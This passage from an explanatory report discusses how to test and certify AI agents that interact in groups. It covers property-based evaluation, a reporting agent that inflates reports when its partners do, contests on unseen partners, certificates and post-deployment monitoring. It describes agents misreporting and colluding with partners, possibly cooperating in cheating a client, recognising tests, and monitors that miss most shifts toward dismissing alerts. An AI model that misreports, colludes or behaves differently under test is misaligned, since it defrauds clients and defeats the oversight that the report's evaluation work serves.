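The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues against relying on simulated groups at all. It gives several reasons:

- Simple games are too unlike real deployments, while in complex ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
- Current models react to how a game is worded, and may have met the classic games in training.
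- A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, which could falsely reassure the tester.
- A model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test.

The alternative is to measure the capabilities and propensities that shape how an agent interacts. A capability is something the agent can do, such as deceive a partner, and a propensity is its tendency to do it. The Foundation lists 27 properties in five clusters: basic motives, understanding of itself and others, communication and commitment, response to norms, and strategic ability. One property is trustworthiness, which the Foundation describes as keeping commitments even when this leaves the agent worse off, and avoiding commitments the agent may not be able to keep. Researchers would have to establish how much of each property an agent has and how that property affects the outcome of interactions.

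For the reporting agent, this could work very well. A tester who knew that the agent had no dislike of misreporting, understood the payoffs and judged its partners correctly could work out the threshold of 2/3 without a sweep. The number of tests also grows more slowly as models are added. Measuring 27 properties in five models takes 135 assessments, and a sixth model adds 27 more. Adding a sixth model to the full sweep for one agent with nine partners adds 1,287 mixes.

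Predicting the outcome from the properties is difficult. Magistrali and Shani's test of a lone agent with invented histories measured something like one of these properties, how far the agent follows its partners. The test predicted conduct well under the clear rule but was off by 18 points in the borderline case. The Foundation warns that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and that its own analysis could become obsolete if researchers have missed or misdefined an important property.

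The two approaches work better together. A developer could use measured properties to predict the response curve, then test whole groups where the prediction is least certain or a mistake would do the most harm. The Foundation accepts simulations as checks on a prediction. If the groups behave as predicted, the developer has some reason to trust the prediction for mixes it hasn't tested. But until researchers can reliably predict group conduct from properties, good component scores shouldn't replace a group test.

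### Populations that don't exist yet

A sweep over behaviours can cover some future agents that a sweep over current models would miss. Nobody can test an agent with partners that other companies haven't built, but the reporting agent responds to whether its partner is likely to inflate, regardless of which company made it, and scripts can already produce every value of q from 0 to 1.

This works only if new partners behave in familiar ways. A future partner might offer to share its profit from inflating, which would change the payoffs, or argue for inflation more persuasively than any script. The alert-triage study shows the problem on a small scale, since its forecast missed the effect of adding arguments to the adversaries' dismissals.

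Developers can at least measure how well an agent copes with partners it hasn't met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest designed for this. Contestants wrote the software around a language model and practised on public scenarios, but the organisers scored the agents on scenarios they had kept private. Copies of the tested agent made up most of the group in some of these scenarios and a minority in others. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

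A developer with access to five models could do something similar by tuning its agent with four of them and testing it with the fifth. A large drop in good conduct would be a reason to limit the agent to familiar partners. A small drop would be only moderate evidence that the agent will behave well with future models, because next year's models may differ from all five in the same way. The contest's organisers designed their scenarios so that cooperation benefited everyone. An agent that does well in them may be just as ready to cooperate in cheating a client, so a test of trustworthiness needs some scenarios in which the right response is to refuse.

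### What a certificate should cover

A certificate based on these tests should name the populations it covers and the conditions that affect the agent's choice. For the reporting agent, it might read: "At least 99% of the agent's reports are accurate when no more than 60% of its partners inflate theirs and the penalty for inflating alone is at least twice the gain from inflating together. The agent was tested with five named models that couldn't exchange messages." The certificate has to include the penalty because the threshold also depends on it.

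No system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), technical standard or regulator's guidance from 2026 appears to require tests across a stated range of populations. Proposals for such tests come mainly from researchers, such as Willis and colleagues and the team behind the simulated towns.

Someone also has to monitor the population after deployment. Suppose a marketplace audits 200 reports chosen at random and finds that 55% are inflated. Because of sampling error, the true share could be from about 48% to 62%, so the marketplace can't tell whether it is still within the certificate's limit of 60%. With 1,000 audits and the same result, the range narrows to about 52–58%. The operator should have the agent retested before the share reaches the limit, and when a new model becomes common or the payoffs change. The retest doesn't have to repeat the whole sweep, but it should cover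 the mixes that have become more likely.

When no developer controls the mix of agents, whoever runs the marketplace should be responsible for measuring it, because they can see agents from every company. They also hold the records of ordinary interactions that a forecast like Magistrali and Shani's would need. If there is no marketplace, as when companies' agents email each other, the companies would have to pool their audit results, and it is less clear who could make them do so.

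Monitoring should cover the agents' conduct as well as the mix of agents, because an agent can change its behaviour while the mix stays the same. Magistrali and Shani looked for early warnings in the fluctuations of 84 groups. An alarm set to go off in at most a tenth of normal periods gave advance notice of only 1 of the 18 times that most of the honest agents began dismissing alerts. An operator who can't count on a warning needs a way to replace agents or hand their decisions back to people as soon as the bad conduct appears.
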